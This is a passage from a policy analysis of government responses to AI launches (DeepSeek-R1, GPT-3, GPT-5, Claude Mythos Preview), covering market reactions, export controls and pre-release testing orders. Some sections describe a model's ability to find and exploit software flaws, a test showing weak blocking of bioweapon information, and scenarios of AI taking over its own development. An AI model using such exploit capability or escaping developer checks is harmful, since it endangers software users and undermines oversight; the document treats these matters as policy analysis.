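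The four cases also influenced one another. European legislators asked for a summit before Britain announced one, the Italian block prompted other authorities to look at ChatGPT, and the same open letters circulated in London, Brussels and Washington. Their similarity is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The differences are more informative, because governments that had read the same news in the same months mostly responded with whatever tools they already had.

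## DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: a market crash and a turn towards competition with China

The next launch to alarm Washington came from China. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump began his second term, the company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1. A week later Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, lost $589 billion in market value in a day. About a month earlier, DeepSeek had published the cost figure that frightened investors.

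| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases its V3 model and a technical report with the training cost |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, which it built on V3 |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17%; Trump speaks about DeepSeek that evening |
| 6 February | Two House members propose banning DeepSeek from government devices |
| 8 April | A House subcommittee holds a hearing on DeepSeek |
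| 18 December | A defence act that names DeepSeek becomes law |

### What DeepSeek had published by December

Liang Wenfeng, who ran the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek. The company's V3 language model has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) gave test scores comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a training cost of $5.576 million. It also mentioned the R1 series by name, because DeepSeek had used R1 models to improve V3's reasoning. An analyst who read the report that month would have known V3's cost and approximate quality, and that DeepSeek had a reasoning model.

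R1, released in January, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on maths and science tests, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank. DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model produced, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek's free app showed the public the model's reasoning as it worked, while OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, suspects that this difference was one of the main reasons R1 got so much attention.

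R1's capability explains less of the reaction, since the model set no record on Epoch's index, where o1 kept the top score until March. As with ChatGPT, the public got free and easy access to something specialists had already seen.

### Why Nvidia's shares fell

Nvidia's 17% fall on 27 January was the largest one-day loss of value in American stock-market history, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history* reported. The previous record, about $279 billion, was also Nvidia's.

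Investors took a week to react. Taboga finds that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses of the model had circulated. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT. American companies had also just announced very large spending plans. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a data-centre venture, the week before, and Meta had said on Friday 24 January that it would invest up to $65 billion that year.

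The losses suggest that investors were mostly worried about demand for chips. An index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%, while Meta, a big buyer of chips, rose 1.9%. Taboga compares this with July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a strong model priced much like its American rivals. The S&P 500, a broad US share index, fell 1.5% both times, but Nvidia lost only 4.6% in 2026, and two other Chinese AI companies lost far more. This fits the idea that DeepSeek's low cost, more than the arrival of a strong Chinese model, caused the crash. Taboga doesn't claim to have shown this, because both launches came during an earnings season and the second overlapped with fighting between the United States and Iran.

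Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". He argues that when training becomes cheaper, companies spend the same money on better models, so they don't buy fewer chips. According to Taboga, demand for AI chips did not decline in the following eighteen months, so investors may have reacted to a threat that did not exist.

Unlike ChatGPT's launch, the crash was still a sudden loss to an identifiable group of people on a definite day, and the public learned of it when officials did. By Birkland's criteria, it is a better focusing event than the R1 launch that set it off.

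### What the training cost covered

DeepSeek's engineers calculated the $5.576 million figure by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours of V3's final training by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and a cluster of 2,048 could do the work in just under two months.

The technical report states that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips, because it only estimates the cost of renting chips for one training run. Amodei cites reports, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion. If those reports are right, the final run used about 4% of the chips, and DeepSeek's total spending wasn't vastly different from that of American developers.

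The $5.576 million figure was for V3, although many people quoted it as R1's. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further through trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. A later peer-reviewed account put the computing cost of that stage at about $294,000.

The cost of V3's final training run is best compared with what other companies spent on computation for theirs. Taboga quotes estimates from Stanford University's AI Index of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. V3's run cost far less than either, but comparing it with the billions that American companies spend in total greatly exaggerates the difference.

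### Whether V3 was on trend

Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend has three steps:

1. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 came somewhat less than a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it should have cost three to four times less.
2. He judges V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by about as much as halving the training budget would make it. A model on trend could therefore cost about eight times less.
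3. Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, so DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

Eight times DeepSeek's figure is about $45 million, so V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost that much or less, though Amodei didn't publish Sonnet's exact cost. He concluded that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve", and that people should have taken notice a month earlier because of V3, not R1.

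Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion from different numbers in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025). He told Congress that V3 performed about as well as Sonnet, came out eight months later and cost about a tenth as much. He also assumed that costs fall fourfold a year, and said that V3 wasn't too far off that trend. But at that rate, costs fall only about 2.5-fold in eight months and take about twenty months to fall tenfold, so by Fist's own figures V3 was roughly a year ahead of trend.

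The two men disagree about how good V3 was and how much Sonnet cost. Fist relied on an outside estimate of the computation behind Sonnet. Amodei knows the real figure, but he also has a commercial reason to play down a cheaper rival. Outsiders can't settle this, so V3's cost could have been anywhere from on trend to about a year ahead of trend. Llama 3.1 came out only five months before V3 and, by the Stanford estimate, cost about thirty times as much, which supports the view that V3 was a surprise.

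Others saw a much sharper break. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), named after a theory that evolution happens in bursts, calls R1 a "punctuation event" that overturned the assumption that advanced AI needed massive, American-controlled computing power. It mistakenly attributes V3's training cost to R1, and continued demand for chips counts against its conclusion. The training method is a better argument for surprise. One reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong copy of the essay, objected that Amodei had ignored R1-Zero, a sister model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples.

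Even Amodei thought it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate an expected cut in cost. A trend line for cost doesn't predict which country's companies will reach the next point first. In June 2024, Adam Thierer, an advocate of light regulation, had told a congressional committee that America was lucky not to have to worry about such a surprise from China.

### Washington's response

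On the evening of the crash, Trump told House Republicans in Miami that DeepSeek was a "wake-up call" for American companies and said they needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". Quartz reported that he also described a cheaper way to get the same result as a positive. Meyer (2025), writing in *Fortune* the next day, thought the administration had been as blindsided as investors.

Within three days, lawmakers and companies were asking Trump to tighten controls on chip exports, according to a briefing by the law firm Mintz, *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025). On 6 February Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, proposed banning DeepSeek's app from federal devices. The government already had a similar policy for the Chinese-owned video app TikTok (Brown, *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*, 2025). By April,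 NASA and the Navy had imposed their own bans.

Export controls were harder to agree on, because people drew opposite lessons from R1. Some thought DeepSeek had got round the controls by using its chips more efficiently, which made the controls look useless or even counterproductive. Amodei argued that efficiency makes each chip more valuable, so it matters more to deny chips to China. In his view, a country can smuggle tens of thousands of chips, but not the millions he expected the strongest models to need by 2026 or 2027. He had called for tighter controls before R1 came out, and he wanted them to cover the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that companies could still sell to China.

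In April the administration began to require licences for H20 sales, which Nvidia expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion. In the same week the House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek and wrote to Nvidia about its sales. The committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) called the app "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal" and cited reports that DeepSeek used over 60,000 Nvidia chips. DeepSeek may have affected the timing of the licence requirement, but the government had been tightening chip controls since 2022. The restriction also didn't last, as Nvidia announced in July that officials had promised to grant the licences.

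The most lasting result is Section 1532 of the annual defence act that Trump signed on 18 December 2025, which bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek or High-Flyer. The Pentagon had 30 days to remove it, and contractors may not use it in their work for the department, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI Governance Tracker Roundup 4*. Unlike Biden's 2023 order, this law names the developer. It was also easier to pass than a general AI law, because Congress passes a defence act every year. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, observes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has gone through these acts.

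By then public interest had faded, at least among the Bluesky users covered by one study. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked posts about five families of AI models in seventeen communities on the social network, mostly academics and people interested in AI. DeepSeek's launch in January 2025 produced the highest peak in the data, which run to August 2026, but talk of DeepSeek soon fell to a low level and stayed there. Bluesky's users aren't typical of the public. Still, the ban passed almost eleven months after the launch, so legislators evidently didn't need continuing public excitement to finish it.

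### Racing with China

At the House hearing "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive" on 8 April, the chairman, Jay Obernolte, cited a test in which DeepSeek's model was worse than any other at blocking information about biological weapons, according to Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *Transcript*. At the Senate hearing of May 2023, senators had heard proposals to license powerful models in response to such dangers. Obernolte instead concluded that the United States had to lead in AI under "light-touch" rules, because it couldn't risk burdening its own companies while China raced ahead.

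The Democrats criticised Trump for dismissing government scientists and cutting research, but they also wanted to win the AI race. One witness, Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, warned that a Cold War approach would benefit nobody. According to the R Street Institute, Thierer used the occasion to recommend blocking state AI laws. This is a clear case of policy entrepreneurship, because R1 had no particular connection with state laws.

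The turn towards competition began before the crash. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day R1 came out, and three days later he signed another that made American "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy. The change of president would probably have ended talk of licensing even without DeepSeek. DeepSeek gave the new policy a named rival and gave Democrats a reason to support parts of it. Mintz had suggested in January that the shock might make Trump rethink his hands-off approach. The administration did intervene more, but against Chinese developers and chip sales to China, and it left American developers free to release what they liked.

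Fist told the subcommittee that DeepSeek's research was publicly available "and yet its impact caught Washington off guard". Officials at first had to rely on DeepSeek's own account of its models. He wanted a government team to assess foreign models before they made headlines, and suggested that the AI Safety Institute, the American counterpart of the British body, could host it. That June the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on promoting the industry. In September, eight months after the crash, the centre published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

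## Launches that brought little policy response: GPT-3 and GPT-5

Studying only launches that governments reacted to, such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, would give the impression that launches usually lead governments to act. Of the fourteen models that set a record on Epoch's index between March 2023 and the end of 2025, GPT-4 is the only one for which there is a strong case that it changed what governments did.

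GPT-3 and GPT-5 make better comparisons than most of the other record-setting releases, which were updates that few people outside the industry expected to matter. Specialists saw GPT-3 as a large advance, and the public had waited more than two years for GPT-5.

### GPT-3 in 2020

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many. The extra size let GPT-3 pick up a task from a few examples in the request, so a user could type some English words with their French translations and it would translate the next word. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, METR estimates GPT-3's time horizon at nine seconds, compared with about two seconds for the best model of 2019. That is roughly two doublings in fifteen months, close to METR's long-run average of one every seven months, so GPT-3 was a big step but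 an expected one.

Few people could try GPT-3, because OpenAI admitted developers from a waiting list until November 2021. Newspapers wrote about the model, and in September 2020 *The Guardian* ran an opinion piece by GPT-3 that the paper's editors had assembled from eight drafts. Readers saw the best passages and could not find out what a typical answer looked like. Altman complained in the summer of 2020 that the hype was "way too much".

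When GPT-3 appeared, legislators were working on AI, but not on models like it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law seven months later, but its sponsors had introduced a version before GPT-3, and it dealt mainly with research. The European Commission's draft AI Act came eleven months after GPT-3 and had no provisions specific to such models. France's attempt to add some in 2022 may be the earliest legislative response, and it came nearly two years after GPT-3.

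ChatGPT was easier to use than GPT-3 and open to people outside the software industry, which may explain part of the gap in political reaction. GPT-3 also came out in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had little attention to spare. The pandemic is a weaker explanation for 2022, when GPT-3 and its successors were still on sale and most governments were still ignoring them.

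### GPT-5's place on the trend

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default model in ChatGPT, so unlike with GPT-3, access was not an obstacle. It scored 150.0 on the ECI, up from the record of 147.5 that o3-pro had set two months earlier. Epoch AI measures a gain of 14 points a year for reasoning models, or about 2.3 points in two months, so GPT-5's gain of 2.5 points was close to the trend.

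GPT-5's name invited people to compare its improvement over GPT-4 with GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. Both gains fit the long-term trend. The second was smaller, but it took 29 months instead of 34. By this measure, progress was slightly faster before GPT-5, with the time horizon doubling every 6.2 months, compared with every 6.6 months before GPT-4.

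Other comparisons made GPT-5 look much weaker. Alex Wilkins wrote in *New Scientist* that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and he gave *Obsolete* two examples. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 only a few points more. On HumanEval, a coding test, the scores were 0%, 67% and 93.4%. But GPT-4's score on MMLU left GPT-5 at most 14 points to gain. On a set of difficult maths problems where GPT-4o had scored 9.3% in 2024, OpenAI reported nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro, the most powerful version.

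### Why users were disappointed

Most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had already reached the public in other models. The record on the index rose by almost 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and nine models released in between account for all but 2.5 of those points. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since GPT-4's year in the lead, and the median model has held the lead for about seven weeks. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) lists OpenAI's releases in between as 4o, 4o-mini, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and 4.1. Anyone who had kept up with them compared GPT-5 with a model a few months old.

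OpenAI had also raised expectations. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the company knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Before the launch he said that GPT-5 had scared him, and he compared it to having an expert with a PhD on any topic. The name implied a much bigger model, because each new number had until then meant far more training computation. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* suggests that OpenAI could have avoided the bad headlines by giving the GPT-5 name to o3.

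The launch went badly. GPT-5 sends each request to one of several models, and the software that chooses between them malfunctioned. Epoch's score is for a version that reasons at length, so users whose questions went to a quicker model got weaker performance. OpenAI also withdrew its older models without warning, and many users missed GPT-4o's warmer manner. The company soon brought GPT-4o back, and Altman conceded that it had "totally screwed up" parts of the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

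Some of the disappointment was fair. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that GPT-5 did about as well as OpenAI's existing models on several coding benchmarks and clearly worse than xAI's Grok 4 on a test of abstract puzzles. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford judged that the model's result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was an advance in line with the trend. Buyers choosing between products had good reason to be unimpressed, but comparing GPT-5 with its rivals at the time can't show whether the whole field is slowing down.

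### Talk of a plateau

Within days of GPT-5's launch, commentators were asking whether AI had stopped improving. On 11 August The Conversation (2025) published an academic's article on whether GPT-5 meant that AI had plateaued. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, argued that companies were now improving finished models in ways that produce better products but not large leaps in ability. The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". These articles can be tied to the launch because their writers cited GPT-5 as the reason for the question.

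Talk of a financial bubble is harder to attribute to GPT-5. Unlike DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 had not set off a fall in AI shares. Technology shares slipped in August after a widely discussed MIT report found that 95% of companies' generative-AI projects had produced no return. Some of the change in mood came from the industry. Altman said that month that investors were overexcited about AI. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, notes that by then Altman was calling "AGI" an unhelpful term.

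### What officials made of it

Two days after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, posted a statement on X saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints it in full. Sacks argued that people worried about AI had predicted a rapid takeoff in which one model improves itself and leaves the rest behind, but that five American companies were instead overtaking one another with models of similar ability. He called this a "best case scenario" and said that predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI.

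Similar scores are evidence that no company is pulling far ahead, but they don't show how fast all the companies are improving. Five companies could reach a dangerous capability within weeks of each other. Sacks's argument counts against the forecast that a single system will suddenly win, but not against a gradual takeoff.

He referred to "the latest releases" but named neither GPT-5 nor any law. Lichtenberg (2025) reported the post in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* without mentioning GPT-5, though other commentators linked it to the model. Soon afterwards Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". He didn't name a law either, and there seems to be no record of an official citing GPT-5 as an argument against a specific rule.

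Evidence of a wider effect in Washington is mostly anecdotal. Obsolete quotes AI safety advocate Dave Kasten, who was surprised by how many people there were already asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Transformer's prediction that policymakers would come to see preparing for very powerful AI as less urgent is plausible, but it isn't evidence that they did.

The administration had opposed strong rules since January. Obsolete points out that Sacks's post came shortly before Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China, but Nvidia had already announced in July that officials would grant the licences. In August, Trump added a price of 15% of the sales. GPT-5 gave officials a convenient argument against strong rules, but they would probably have made the same decisions without it.

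Politicians kept paying attention to AI after GPT-5 came out. In the week after the launch, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation, and senators of both parties criticised Meta. The document revealed a definite harm to an identifiable group, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires. On 29 September, seven weeks after the launch, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, which required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, although a trade association had urged him to oppose it. If the launch reduced political attention, it reduced attention to the prospect of much more powerful AI, not to AI in general.

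Even that effect didn't last in Washington. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the White House reconsidering its position in the spring of 2026 and attributes the change to Claude Mythos Preview.

### Forecasts that moved later

Some well-known forecasters pushed back their dates for very powerful AI around the time of GPT-5's launch, which made it look as if the model had changed their minds. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

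Greenblatt calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024. He still moved his dates later because he had thought progress might speed up much more, with models reaching eight-hour tasks by that summer. GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes. The launch prompted him to write, but when a reader on Redwood Research's blog asked whether he was reading too much into one model, he replied that the change "isn't mostly from GPT-5".

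| Forecast | Before | After | Link to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, research automated by start of 2029 | 25% | 15% | Small, by his own account |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, median date for AGI | 2028 | End of 2029, in August | Indirect; he endorsed Greenblatt's reasoning |
| Eli Lifland, median date for AGI | 2031 | 2033, in July | None; he moved before the launch |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, date for AGI | July 2031 | November 2033, over the whole year | Unclear |

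Kokotajlo and Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The dates in the table come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which attributes Lifland's change partly to corrections in the group's model.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, attributes the Metaculus shift to what researchers learned about reasoning models. Training on maths and code, where a computer can check the answers, hadn't made models much better at messier jobs such as booking a flight. More than two thirds of the gain from reasoning models had come from giving them longer to think, which is too expensive to repeat at the same scale. He isn't confident in this explanation, since companies have often found something new to scale up. He says the story that GPT-5 failed was popular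 among journalists and academics but had little to do with why forecasters changed their predictions.

### Small steps and falling attention

Altman had defended frequent releases before Congress in May 2023, saying that "people and our institutions need time to update and adjust". OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment, and it rests on the hopeful view of gradual takeoff. According to Transformer, it mostly worked until GPT-5. Obsolete suggests that the policy itself may be flawed, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 arrived so close together that the public came to expect a shock each time and now dismisses ordinary progress as failure.

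The GPT-5 launch supports at least part of that suspicion. Commentators grew more sceptical about AI's future on the day the best score went up, and some officials repeated this view. A launch can therefore reduce attention to where AI is heading even while the trend continues. The size of this effect is uncertain, because nobody seems to have measured officials' attention before and after August 2025.

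Small steps can also get past the people who check them. Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and modify. It had tested whether they could help someone make biological weapons, and concluded that they might "marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with other downloadable models. *Obsolete* objects that a company can say this about every release. If each of ten releases increases a dangerous ability by 10% over the previous one, the tenth has about 2.6 times the original ability, though none looked alarming compared with the one before it.

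## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: a model announced but withheld

Governments did little when OpenAI released GPT-5 to everyone with a ChatGPT account. Eight months later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which only about fifty organisations could use. The same day, the US Treasury Secretary called the heads of the biggest American banks to a meeting about it. Over the next twelve weeks the Trump administration planned to test AI models before release, cancelled the plan, adopted a weaker one, and then used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's newest models.

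### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's claims concerned two computer security skills, both of which an attacker needs. One is finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in a program that an attacker could use. The other is building exploits, the code or inputs that turn a flaw into access or damage.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Over a few weeks, the company's staff had used its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find thousands of serious flaws in widely used software that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million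 times.

Anthropic described in detail only flaws that developers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published just a cryptographic hash, which would let it prove later what it had known without revealing the flaw to attackers in the meantime. Outsiders could therefore check only a small part of Anthropic's claim on the day of the announcement.

Anthropic said it had no plans to offer the model to everyone. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone else had a model as good. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in free use. In the long term, it aimed to sell equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers.

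In the system card, the technical report released with the model, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe to be low and said its safety policy didn't require it to withhold the model. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. They had first spent 24 hours checking whether it was likely to damage the company's own systems. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a later post by Anthropic researchers, named exploits as a main reason for the decision. The researchers were most worried that the model could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack.

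OpenAI had also withheld a model, GPT-2, in 2019. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it the only earlier model that its developer at first kept from the public entirely. OpenAI didn't know what would happen if anyone could produce text on demand, and GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos Preview was different because it posed the specific danger that attackers could use it to break into most of the world's software. But the precedent gave sceptics a reason to suspect that Anthropic was exaggerating.

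### April: the banks and the White House

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the bank heads at the Treasury on 7 April. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those called in. Many of them were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, also said this when he confirmed the Treasury meeting on television. Their presence in Washington makes the meeting look a little less like an emergency, though officials still arranged it at short notice.

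US officials could act on the first day because Anthropic had been discussing the model with them before it told the public. The announcement therefore fails Birkland's test that policymakers and the public learn of an event at the same time, since some officials knew first and knew more. It fits another part of his definition, that the harm is concentrated on a particular community, better than ChatGPT's launch did. Banks and others who run large, old computer systems could recognise themselves as the group that might be harmed.

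On 10 April Hassett said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out", but Anthropic had described the decision as its own. No law gave the government a role in that decision, so Hassett's account overstated officials' control.

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after Amodei, its chief executive, refused to let the military use its software for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but that instruction was on hold while the two sides fought in court. Yet on 17 April Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to the model, and one official said every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic.

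Another official told Axios that Anthropic was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and succeeding. That is a hostile view from inside a bitter dispute, but Anthropic chose the date of the announcement and clearly did gain political access ten days later. The issue had the attention of Trump's senior staff at this stage but apparently not of Trump, who said "I have no idea" when reporters asked him about the meeting (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026)).

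### May: testing agreements and a cancelled signing

On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of Britain's testing institute, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often give the centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, presumably most of them before April. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in August 2024, under President Biden.

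The White House was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI models before federal, state or local governments used them. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites two people familiar with the plan, one of whom said it was in the works before Mythos. One anonymous source is thin evidence, but the older testing agreements support that account. Axios adds that many of the ideas had been in the Biden order that Trump revoked on his first day. The announcement seems to have pushed along something officials had already begun, as Kingdon said symbols do.

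Hassett then proposed a much stronger measure. On 6 May he said the administration might issue an order under which future models would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). Gary Marcus had also suggested the Food and Drug Administration to senators as an example to follow three years earlier. The administration backed away from drug-style approval that evening, when Wiles posted that it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026).

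The order officials drafted was far milder. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a leaked version, under which companies could choose to give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, would evaluate models in secret, and civilian agencies would help decide which models to cover. The Treasury would set up a system for sharing information about software flaws. Under one clause, the order could not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. Görgen, a Brazilian official who works on digital policy, objects that spy agencies test in secret and answer to their own government, so users in other countries would learn nothing from the results.

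Trump was due to sign the plan for voluntary tests on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony while company executives were travelling to it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken to him since the previous evening. Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, had reportedly told officials that week that he wouldn't oppose the plan. He then told Trump that voluntary tests would work like licences in practice and that a later president could make them compulsory. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that".

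Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported the plan. Musk and Zuckerberg, who advised against it, run companies that develop competing models. Public opinion was against their advice. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, 79% wanted the government to test models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter and campaigns for such rules, so its questions may have encouraged those answers. But more than 60 of Trump's prominent supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week asking for compulsory tests.

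This case illustrates the difference between the agenda window and the decision window described by Herweg and colleagues. Six weeks after the announcement, officials had a problem, a written solution and considerable public support, but three people with direct access to the president were enough to stop it.

### June: a voluntary order, then a ban

On 2 June Trump signed a revised order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Participation was still voluntary, and the government's early access had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to the newsletter article *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). Sacks now praised the order. *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from the conservative site NewsBusters, quotes him saying that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme.

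The same day, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In the spring, the White House had reportedly stopped the company from widening access, citing national security and a shortage of computing power, so the government was already restricting one model without a written procedure.

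A week later Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to selected partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale (*Behold Mythos!*). On 12 June a government export-control directive led to the suspension of access to both, according to a page by the software vendor Bike4Mind (*Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*). Export controls normally limit what foreigners can obtain, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, describe the result as a worldwide ban. They add that the government barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model for fear of similar risks. Officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June.

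The administration signed an order that disclaimed compulsory control and, ten days later, imposed a control stricter than any in the order. The preceding gain in capability was small. Fable 5 had raised the record on Epoch's index by only 0.8 points, and Epoch judged Mythos 5 only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. As with ChatGPT, the change that mattered was in access, since Fable 5 was the first model of this kind that anyone could buy.

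A vulnerability reportedly triggered the decision, though Anthropic said many openly available models shared it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins doubt that safety was the only reason, because Anthropic and the government have clashed often. They think the standards were unknown and the legal authority was contested. Phillips-Robins advised Biden's commerce secretary, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the reversal within three weeks supports the complaint.

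Officials were also fighting over who was in charge. The Commerce Department wanted to keep control of testing, which the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, thought Bessent's Treasury had become too involved. Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough. Cairncross's head of policy was about to leave, and the White House would lose some of the little technical knowledge it had.

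### Britain and Canada

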